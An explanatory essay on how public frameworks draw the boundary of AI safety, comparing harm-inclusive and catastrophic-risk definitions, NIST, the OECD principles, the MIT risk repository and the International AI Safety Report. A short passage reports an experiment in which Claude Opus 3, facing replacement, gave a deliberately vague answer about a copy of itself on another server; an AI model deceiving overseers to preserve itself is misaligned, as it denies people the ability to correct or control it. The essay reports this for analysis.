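# What counts as AI safety in public frameworks: all harms from AI, or catastrophic risks only

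## What a boundary around AI safety decides

AI safety usually means work that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, but researchers, governments and companies disagree about which harms it covers. If a developer assigns ten people to reduce bias in the advice its model gives employers about job applicants, the definition determines whether those people count as safety staff.

Some people close to the subject would count bias as a safety risk. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, whether unacceptable bias by an AI was a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it was. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, had listed discrimination in sifting job applications as an accidental harm, alongside crashes of self-driving cars. Yet *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's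 introduction to the same event, left bias to other bodies, so the ten people would not be counted under its agenda.

These answers reflect two ways of setting the boundary. A *harm-inclusive boundary* includes any serious harm from AI, such as bias, privacy loss and misinformation. A *catastrophic-risk boundary* includes only very large harms, mainly mass-casualty misuse (someone using an AI system to help kill many people) and loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it).

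Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define the harm-inclusive boundary exactly. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition has no threshold, so it is slightly wider even than "serious harm", and the ten people easily meet it. They expect that many safety researchers would agree with the definition on seeing it, but they also collect evidence that people in the field work with a narrower one and often treat research on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

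On the narrow side, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that a frontier AI system is safe, cites a definition of catastrophic harm that starts at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a stricter filter from one developer's policy. The developer considers a risk only if it meets four conditions: there is a plausible causal path to the outcome; the outcome would be catastrophic; it would be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with existing tools; and it would either be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Bias in hiring advice arguably fails the last three: its harm is not catastrophic, employers discriminated long before language models existed, and a company can correct a biased tool.

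### Four questions on which definitions differ

The two boundaries differ in the size of the harms they include. Definitions of AI safety also differ on which kinds of harm, which causes, and which AI systems they cover.

People who use the word "catastrophic" mean very different levels of severity by it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at, for example, more than one million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of damage. That death toll is hundreds of times the "thousands of deaths" above. The paper notes that an earlier forecasting exercise used 800 million deaths. Forecasting tournaments with such demanding definitions produced probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, while the experts surveyed for the paper gave at least 10 percent to most of the risks they rated. The difference in definitions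 must account for some of this gap, but not all of it, because different people answered different questions.

A framework can also exclude the most severe risks. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI safety risks in India's digital public goods, sorts risks into 37 classes and leaves out existential and catastrophic risks as speculative in the country's present circumstances. The exclusions include economy-wide job loss. *Astra* therefore uses the term "AI safety" for nearly the opposite of what a framework limited to catastrophic risks would cover.

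The kind of harm is a separate matter. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) write that safety engineers have traditionally counted harm to human health, property and the environment. They argue that in discussions of AI, the term "safety" has since spread to systemic injustice, speculative existential risks and milder harms such as effects on mental wellbeing. On their account, advocates of both boundaries have broadened the engineers' term. *Risk of What* proposes an intermediate line, where safe AI concerns physical and psychological harm and ethical AI adds social, political and economic harm. On that view, unfair job rejections would mostly belong to ethics, however many applicants they affected.

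A high bar for severity may not by itself exclude social harms from AI safety, because experts think some of them could be catastrophic. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, and participants could read one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their ratings. The experts judged how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity by 2030. Assuming no new precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. False or misleading information ranked among the five most severe risks, with a mean severity of 3.44 out of 5 and a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 3.49 and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment above 10 percent even on the assumption that governments and companies took cost-effective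 precautions.

These numbers are averages of personal belief, and they depend partly on the scale, which treated civilization-scale damage to democratic norms or privacy as catastrophic, on a par with a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that small changes in wording could move a risk above or below the 10 percent line. The interval for false information, 8.9 to 18.1 percent, already includes that line. The figures are weak as forecasts, but they better support the more modest claim that someone who wants misinformation outside AI safety probably has to exclude it for the kind of harm it is, because a threshold based on size will not reliably exclude it. A threshold that counts only deaths might, but counting only deaths is already a choice about which kinds of harm matter.

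Harms can also be divided by cause, as the International AI Safety Report does. Someone may deliberately use an AI system to do harm (malicious use), a system may fail or behave harmfully without anyone intending it (malfunction), or harm may come from wide deployment across society. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) equated AI safety with reducing the risk of accidents. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise restricts safety to unintended harm and assigns misuse to the separate field of security. Its definition is otherwise broad, covering harm of any size to individuals, environments and institutions. It includes the ten people but excludes a colleague who stops the same model from helping a terrorist.

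Finally, definitions differ in which systems they cover. Some cover only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or only the most capable part of it, the "frontier". These definitions leave out a small firm's CV-sorting software, although it can discriminate just as a chatbot can. Definitions of the frontier vary too. In July 2023 four AI companies defined frontier models as ones that *exceed* the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Read literally, this excludes every model already on the market, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that such a moving threshold would shield existing models from regulation. For its summit the UK government wrote "match or exceed", which includes the best current models. Its discussion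 paper for the same event still left out AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, because it cannot perform a wide enough range of tasks.

The summit is also the clearest case of a broad definition of AI safety combined with a narrow scope. Its organizers wrote that AI safety had no universally agreed definition, and they took it to mean work that prevents or reduces harm from AI. The harm could be intended or not, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological or economic. A few lines later, the organizers limited the summit to frontier AI, plus a few dangerous narrow systems, and to the risks of misuse and loss of control. They thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were better addressed through existing international processes and domestic policy. The discussion paper from the same month was broader in scope, with a section from the UK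 government on bias and fairness alongside those on misuse and loss of control.

Six definitions give the following answers. The last column is an inference from the wording of each.

| Definition | Severity | Kind of harm | Cause | Systems | Are the ten people inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Any | Any | Any | All AI | Yes |
| Amodei and colleagues | Any | Open | Accidents | Machine learning systems | Unclear |
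| *AI Safety vs. AI Security* | Any | Harm to individuals, environments, institutions | Unintended only | All AI | Yes |
| UK government, general definition | Any | Physical, psychological, economic and others | Deliberate or accidental | All AI | Yes |
| UK government, summit agenda | Significant, up to loss of life | Open | Misuse, loss of control | Frontier AI and a few narrow systems | No |
| Developer's policy in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Catastrophic | Open | Any with a plausible path | The developer's frontier models | No |

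### An inventory of the harms

Frameworks draw on roughly the same set of possible harms, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tried to list. Their AI Risk Repository began in August 2024 with about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) put the total at 1,725 risks from 74 sources. They explain that they compiled the list partly because people may use the same word for different problems or different words for the same problem.

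In its current form, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sets out, the inventory has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors
5. Human-computer interaction, such as overreliance on AI
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

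Biased hiring advice belongs to subdomain 1.1, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. The nearest entry to loss of control is 7.1, AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The word "safety" appears only in the title of the seventh domain, so even a list meant to be comprehensive uses it for just one category.

In an earlier edition with 65 sources, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found that the average document mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains of risk. The broadest, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), mentioned 19. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63 percent of the documents, weapons and cyberattacks in 57 percent, and AI with goals that conflict with human ones in 48 percent. Bias is therefore a common entry, but the repository collects classifications of AI *risk*, and a writer can list something as a risk without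 calling it a matter of safety. The repository also codes each risk by intent. Sources presented 34 percent of the risks as intentional, 35 percent as unintentional, and the rest without a clear intent. A definition of AI safety that covers only accidents therefore excludes at least a third of the listed risks.

Governments also select which risks to address. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used a language model to match more than 950 governance documents to the 24 subdomains. Security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency were among the most covered, and AI welfare, risks from several interacting AI systems, and the devaluation of human effort were the least covered. Governance failure also scored high, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model did not interpret that category well enough for the result to be reliable.

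### How the term reached governments

Before 2016, much of the discussion of AI safety came from what Amodei and colleagues called the "futurist community", academics and non-profits such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that worried about the long-term effects of superintelligent AI. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, moved the subject towards the machine learning of the day. Their running example was an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid them, or switch off its own vision so that it found no mess. They thought that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. They listed privacy, fairness and abuse as "related problems in safety", although biased hiring advice fits their definition of an accident if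 nobody intended the harm. The older meaning persisted in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls the 2016 paper a landmark and describes the field as one that focuses on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence. Others widened the term. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites a 2022 research agenda that added the safety of the wider setting in which people deploy a system.

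In 2023 the UK government used the term "AI safety" for an international meeting at Bletchley Park. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned beforehand that the term was not established and urged a broad definition. The chair's closing statement described misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing concerns. It also included suggestions that wider societal risks might threaten democracy, human rights and equality. The term came from a small research field, and research communities still disagreed about its scope when the government adopted it.

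### Duties, remits and measures

The boundary affects legal duties most directly. A legislature that regulates AI safety has to state which risks a company must assess, report or reduce. If the law covers only catastrophic risks, the ten people's work satisfies no duty under it, so the company could disband the team without breaking the law. Discrimination law might still apply to the hiring decisions, but under a separate statute with a different enforcer. Where the AI safety law sets a threshold in deaths or dollars, that number determines which risks trigger a duty.

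Public bodies divide their work along similar lines. The UK government justified its summit's narrow agenda partly on the grounds that the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI Process were already dealing with other harms. This division avoids duplicated effort, provided the other bodies have the powers and staff to act. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's limits also influence who counts as an expert in it and who takes part in political discussion of it. A government that places bias outside AI safety has little reason to give a bias researcher one of about 100 seats at a safety summit.

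Measures of developers' effort also depend on where the boundary is drawn. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded AI companies in its AI Safety Index of summer 2025, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces the scores for one category, "current harms". These scores reflect performance on safety benchmarks, resistance to attacks, watermarking of AI-generated content and the treatment of user data. A company's work to protect user data can earn credit in this category but would earn none in an index of catastrophic risk alone. Similarly, the ten bias specialists would count towards their employer's safety staff only if AI safety included harms short of catastrophe.

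## NIST and the OECD: safety as one property of trustworthy AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, uses a definition of safety in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) that leaves out bias but sets no minimum size of harm. A system that endangers even one patient is unsafe under this definition, but one that unfairly rejects a million job applicants may count as safe. NIST still wants companies to deal with unfair rejections, under a different heading.

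The framework is voluntary guidance for any organization that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. Congress called for it in a 2020 law. NIST spent 18 months writing it with contributions from more than 240 organizations, and released it on 26 January 2023.

### Seven characteristics

The framework's umbrella term is *trustworthy AI*. In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST gives a trustworthy system seven characteristics:

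1. Valid and reliable: it does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so.
2. Safe: it does not endanger people, property or the environment.
3. Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them.
4. Accountable and transparent: people who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs.
5. Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how it reached an output and what the output means.
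6. Privacy-enhanced: it protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over facts about themselves.
7. Fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST took its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under defined conditions, a safe system must not lead to "a state in which human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". Fearnley and Habli describe traditional safety engineering as concerned with nearly the same harms. NIST also advises organizations to learn from safety work in transport and healthcare.

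That list does not include equal treatment or privacy. If the income a rejected applicant loses counted as property, almost every economic harm would be a safety harm, and NIST would have had much less need for a separate fairness heading.

NIST's definition sets no minimum level of harm, but NIST says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough management. The safety measures it lists include simulation, testing in the field of use, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour. Under this definition, a developer that builds a dependable off switch for an AI agent is doing safety work. So is a hospital that tests a tool for calculating drug doses, even though no failure of that tool would be large enough to count as a catastrophic risk.

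NIST gives privacy its own heading because it associates privacy with autonomy, identity and dignity. AI adds a new privacy risk because a system can infer a person's identity, or a private fact about them, from data that do not state it.

Under fairness, NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias. Systemic bias comes from datasets, an organization's practices and the wider society. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias concerns how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information. All three can occur without any intent to discriminate. NIST adds that a system with little harmful bias can still be unfair, for instance if its predictions are balanced across demographic groups but people with disabilities cannot use it. The work of the ten people in the hiring example falls under fairness.

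NIST uses "safety" in a narrow sense within a broad framework. It wants organizations to manage risks to individuals, groups, society and the planet, whether the impact is high or low. That scope is about as broad as definitions of AI safety that include all harms from AI.

### How organizations trade the characteristics off

An organization often cannot fully achieve all seven characteristics. NIST's examples include tradeoffs between interpretability and privacy, and between interpretability and predictive accuracy. NIST also notes that protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect fairness. Suppose a hospital removes identifying details from the records it uses to train a model. If it has few records from one ethnic group, the lost detail may make the model less accurate for that group, and therefore less fair.

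NIST writes that an analysis can reveal a trade-off, but the right choice depends on the values at stake in the particular setting. It says the organization should make that choice openly and be able to justify it. People must also use their own judgment to choose the metrics and thresholds.

NIST limits this freedom in a few ways. It treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, and it gives priority to safety risks that could cause serious injury or death. It also describes a highly secure but unfair system as undesirable, so a company cannot make up for discrimination with good security. Within those limits, two hospitals could make opposite choices about the sparse records and both follow the framework.

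### Twelve risks of generative AI

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), written under an executive order by President Biden, defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, distinguishes it from the original, which has the same main title. The last column of the table shows one possible grouping of the risks, which NIST offers in a footnote and took partly from the 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report.

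| Risk | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Malicious use |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states confidently ("hallucination") | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime | Malfunction |
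| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorized use or re-identification of personal data | All three |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from heavy computing | Systemic |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Amplified prejudice, worse performance for some groups or languages, overly uniform output | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | Overreliance, emotional entanglement, undue aversion to AI | Malicious use |
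| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, disinformation campaigns | Malicious use |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new openings for attacks on AI systems | Malicious use |
| Intellectual property | Unlicensed copies of protected works, exposed trade secrets | Systemic |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse imagery, intimate images without consent | Malicious use |
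| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data and components that nobody can trace or has properly vetted | Malfunction |

The list is alphabetical, so the position of weapons at the top does not reflect their importance. NIST suggests that organizations may want to allocate resources by the severity and likelihood of each harm. It also assigns every risk to one or more of the seven characteristics. It places help with weapons under "safe" and "explainable and interpretable", so this form of misuse counts as a safety matter in the Profile, although the 2023 framework discusses misuse mainly under security and resilience.

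The footnote puts bias among the malfunctions, so it supports counting biased hiring advice even under a definition of AI safety limited to accidents.

NIST acknowledges that harm from a disparity is hard to measure, because measuring it requires a baseline and people disagree about which one is right. NIST therefore highlights cases in which a person ends up worse off than they would have been without an AI system. The harm is less clear when a model's biased advice leads to the rejection of an applicant whom a prejudiced manager would have rejected anyway.

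The Profile's twelve risks do not include loss of control. NIST covered only risks that had evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The entry on weapons is also cautious, citing research in which language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did. That research tested models from 2024 or earlier, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

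### The OECD's principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. They were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed them by the time of the 2024 update, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. There are five:

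- 1.1: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- 1.2: respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
- 1.3: transparency and explainability
- 1.4: robustness, security and safety
- 1.5: accountability

Fairness and privacy fall under the OECD's Principle 1.2, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in its summary. The OECD therefore treats biased hiring advice as a human rights issue, and its safety principle doesn't cover the ten people either.

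The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* calls for systems that work appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". Unlike NIST, the OECD does not list what safety protects, so readers have to decide which harms are safety harms. The word "unreasonable" also allows some risk.

The OECD is more demanding in another respect. Its principle applies in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, whereas NIST's definition covers only "defined conditions". The OECD also wants people to be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks "undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways. Undue harm need not be physical, so Principle 1.4 would arguably require a way to switch off a hiring model that discriminated badly enough, even though Principle 1.2 covers the discrimination itself.

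The OECD revised the principles on 3 May 2024, partly because of generative AI. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, reports that the revision added work against misinformation and disinformation to the human-centred values in Principle 1.2. The revised Principle 1.4 also calls for mechanisms to strengthen information integrity where technically feasible. Misinformation therefore falls partly under democratic values and partly under Principle 1.4's robustness, security and safety, and the OECD does not specify which of those three it belongs to.

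The revision also moved traceability and risk management from Principle 1.4 to the accountability principle, according to *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*. The OECD's short summary of Principle 1.4 still calls for continual risk assessment.

### A medical chatbot under both frameworks

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions, books appointments and summarizes records for doctors. NIST gives a similar example, in which a confabulated summary of patient information leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. The table sorts that fault and six others, with placements inferred from the wording of the two frameworks.

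| Fault | NIST characteristics | Safety fault under NIST's definition? | OECD principle | Safety fault for the OECD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It invents a normal test result, and a doctor picks the wrong treatment | Valid and reliable; safe | Yes | 1.4 | Yes |
| It misses signs of a heart attack more often when patients write in Spanish | Fair; valid and reliable; safe | Yes | 1.2 and 1.4 | Yes |
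| It offers one ethnic group less convenient appointments, with no effect on health | Fair | No | 1.2 | No |
| It shows one patient's diagnosis to another | Privacy-enhanced; secure and resilient | Usually not | 1.2, and 1.4 if security failed | Security rather than safety |
| It helps a user design a biological weapon | Safe; secure and resilient | Yes | 1.4 | Yes, as foreseeable misuse |
| It writes false claims about vaccines for a disinformation campaign | Valid and reliable; safe if people act on the claims | If it endangers health | 1.2 and 1.4 | Probably |
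| It cannot give a reason for its advice | Explainable and interpretable | No | 1.3 | No |

The heart attack and appointment cases both involve bias, but only the heart attack case is a safety fault, because NIST's definition depends on what a fault endangers. The same kind of error can therefore be a safety matter in a hospital and a fairness matter in an office. Similarly, a leaked diagnosis is usually just a privacy fault, but if the chatbot gives a patient's address to a violent former partner, that is also a safety fault because it endangers the patient's life.

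The two frameworks can also classify the same fault differently. Suppose the hospital has approved the chatbot for adults with minor complaints, but a parent asks about a feverish baby and gets dangerous advice. This use falls outside the conditions the hospital defined, so on a literal reading NIST's definition of "safe" does not cover the fault. NIST instead addresses it under validity and reliability, where it calls for robust systems that minimize harm to people even in unexpected settings. Under the OECD's framework it is clearly a safety fault, because questions from parents are foreseeable.

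### The instruction to remove misinformation, diversity and climate

On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that tasked NIST with revising the framework to eliminate references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice from NIST.

In August 2026, more than a year later, NIST still described the revision as in progress, and the 2023 text stayed online in the meantime. In July 2026 NIST was still telling organizations to prioritize "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in the workforce when they map, measure and manage AI risks.

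Meanwhile, a draft profile from NIST (2025) covered how to secure AI systems, use AI in cyber defence and stop AI-enabled attacks. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, and in November it published papers on AI incidents and on dangerous capabilities.

Those November papers say "SI" because of another White House order. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of AI, so an "SI system" in a NIST document can be an ordinary chatbot.

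The removals would leave the definition of "safe" unchanged, since the instruction does not rule out references to life, health, property or the environment. NIST's summary of the instruction does not mention bias or privacy either. But NIST explains fairness partly in terms of "equality and equity", so it would probably need to reword that heading. The Generative AI Profile would lose more if NIST applied the instruction to it too, because its entry on information integrity covers disinformation campaigns.

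NIST's narrow definition of safety makes misinformation and discrimination easier to remove from its framework. They fall under other headings, which a government can delete one at a time while still saying it supports AI safety. If NIST had defined safety to include these harms, a government would have had to redefine the word to remove them.

### Whether the framework fits frontier models

A common criticism of standards like NIST's is that they suit narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, but fit the most capable general-purpose models badly. The 2023 text partly supports this. NIST describes validation as proof that a system meets the requirements of "a specific intended use", and says accuracy tests should represent the conditions of expected use. A firm that sells CV-sorting software can specify those conditions, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything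 that millions of users will try. The developer therefore does not know in advance which errors will endanger someone's health and which will lose someone a job interview.

NIST has conceded a similar point about its incident-response guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the agency's report on a workshop it held in May 2026. In the report, NIST wrote that procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organizations apply them to AI. Participants warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents could unfold faster than people can react. The concession concerns cybersecurity procedures, not the AI framework, so it supports the criticism only by analogy.

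NIST wrote the framework for any use of AI, not for one kind of system. It asked for robustness even in unanticipated uses, promised regular updates, and has since added guidance for newer models. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) describes draft guidance from NIST's AI centre on automated tests of language models. According to the draft, these tests work best on structured tasks with answers that evaluators can verify, and less well where people interact with the model.

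Later NIST work comes closer to the concerns of frontier developers. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) treats misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as incidents alongside cyberattacks. NIST also plans voluntary principles for cases where highly capable agents act outside their operator's intended scope during training or evaluation, and a group on monitoring and containing agents. Exceeding a task is a step towards loss of control, for which the 2024 Profile had no entry. On 24 November 2026, NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to ask for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

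The criticism is mostly wrong about the definition, because a frontier model that helps start an epidemic endangers life in the sense of the ISO/IEC text, regardless of what its designers intended it for. It is right about the tests, because the 2023 framework has no way to find such dangers in a model with no fixed use. The newer documents begin to provide one, but many are drafts or plans.

### Whom a NIST-based count would include

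Under both frameworks, the ten people's work on hiring advice counts as work on trustworthiness but not on safety, so it does not make them safety staff.

A count that follows NIST's definition of "safe" would include people who test a model for help with weapons, monitor its agents or build shutdown controls. It would also include people whom a catastrophic-risk boundary would exclude, such as those who stop a chatbot from recommending a fatal dose to one patient. A count that follows the whole framework and its Profile would add the ten people, as well as privacy engineers and staff who check training data for copyrighted material. Either count could be described as "based on NIST", so whoever publishes a figure needs to specify which of the two it is.

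Job titles don't settle who counts as safety staff either. If the ten people moved from hiring advice to the hospital chatbot that misses heart attacks in Spanish-speaking patients, they might use the same methods as before, but they would count as safety staff because their work would now protect health.

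## The International AI Safety Report and its narrowing in 2026

The International AI Safety Report starts from what can go wrong, while NIST and the OECD start from the properties a good AI system should have. Nominees of about 30 governments advise on the report, and "safety" is in its title, so its list of risks carries some weight in any argument about what AI safety includes. The January 2025 edition had sections on unreliable answers, bias, and loss of control, in that order. The February 2026 edition has no section on bias but keeps the other two.

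### Who commissions, writes and reviews it

Governments commissioned the Report at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and has final responsibility for it. His teams have produced three editions, each in time for an international summit:

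- Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*: the interim edition, with 75 contributing experts, for Seoul
- Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*: the first full edition, with 96 experts, for Paris
- Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026): the second full edition, with more than 100 experts, for New Delhi

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a full draft then went to four groups of reviewers. One was a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. The others were senior academic advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, civil society groups, and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The writers and Bengio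 therefore formally made the decision to drop bias, and no government had to approve it.

The panel's membership has also changed. In 2025 it included a nominee from the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists China and India among the nominating countries but not the United States, where many frontier developers are based.

The Report summarizes research and recommends no policies, so it creates no duties. Like NIST's grouping of generative AI risks, it has influence through its vocabulary.

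### Three causes, any size of harm

All three editions sort risks into the same three categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The EU's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models.

The report sorts risks by cause, so each category mixes small harms with enormous ones. Malicious use includes both a pupil who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate and a group that builds a biological weapon. In the 2025 edition, malfunctions included both bias and loss of control, which have little in common except that nobody intends them. Bengio described bias as a well-established harm and loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario, which some experts thought implausible and others thought likely within several years. This scheme put the ten people who reduce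 bias in hiring advice in the same category as colleagues who try to keep AI agents under human control.

Bengio and colleagues write that including a risk in the report does not necessarily mean that it is likely, severe or in need of a policy response. The report can therefore cover risks that a definition limited to catastrophic risks would exclude as not severe enough.

Every edition of the Report covers only general-purpose AI, so a small firm's CV-sorting software was outside its scope even in 2025. The 2026 edition defines "general-purpose" fairly broadly, however. It includes AlphaFold 3 because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks, whereas the UK government left an earlier version of AlphaFold out of its summit paper.

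### Risks that fit more than one category

Bengio and colleagues warn that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They put manipulation, for example, under malicious use, which clearly covers a criminal who uses AI-written messages to talk someone out of their savings. But the section on manipulation also describes companion apps, which developers have optimized to keep users engaged and which can foster psychological dependence even though nobody set out to harm the users. That looks more like a malfunction. They add that a flood of manipulative content could erode public trust in information, which would be a systemic risk.

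Manipulation could also contribute to loss of control. In one experiment the edition reproduces, researchers instructed Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting it would be replaced. When the user asked how a copy of the model had reached another server, the model gave a deliberately vague answer.

Privacy is just as hard to classify. Bengio's 2025 edition listed it as a systemic risk, but two of the main examples do not depend on widespread deployment. A model may accidentally reveal personal information from its training data, which is a malfunction, or someone may use a model to infer sensitive facts about a particular person from large amounts of data, which is malicious use. NIST avoided the problem by assigning data privacy to all three groups.

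Because the categories overlap, a topic can lose its own section and still appear elsewhere. The 2026 edition has no section on privacy, but its section on cyberattacks covers data breaches.

### What changed between the editions

The table lists the risk sections of each edition, with some titles shortened.

| Category | 2024 interim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
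| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |
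| Number of risk sections | 13 | 13 | 8 |

The first two editions differ mainly in their titles. The interim edition had a part on risk factors that apply across the categories, and the 2025 edition had one on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The 2026 edition covers open-weight models in its chapter on risk management instead.

The 2026 edition dropped six sections, which had taken up nearly 40 pages of the 2025 edition, and added one on human autonomy. It acknowledges in a footnote that its scope is narrower and gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the earlier edition covered. The footnote does not mention the research divide or market concentration, whose sections were also dropped.

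Some of the material remains in other chapters but is no longer presented as a risk. Electricity is the clearest example. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, enough for millions of American homes. They discuss this as a possible limit on the growth of AI, and conclude that energy will probably not stop that growth before the end of the decade. They also report that models perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, but they treat this as a gap in capability, though in 2025 it could have supported a section on bias.

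The section on manipulation was about public opinion in 2024 and 2025, but its title and focus have since changed. By 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, research had shifted from misleading content broadcast at scale towards subtler effects on individuals, such as chatbots that flatter their users. Misinformation still clearly belongs in this section, although the section is now less about false news. Bias and privacy loss no longer have a section where they clearly belong.

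### The ordinary harms that remain

Although the Report has narrowed, its remaining sections still cover more than catastrophic risks. The sections on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would fit in a report limited to catastrophes, but most of the other five concern harm that usually affects one person, family or company at a time.

The section on criminal content covers voice clones used to trick people into sending money to a supposed relative, and intimate images made without consent. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said someone had made such images of them. The harm to each victim can be serious, but it is far below the usual thresholds for a catastrophe.

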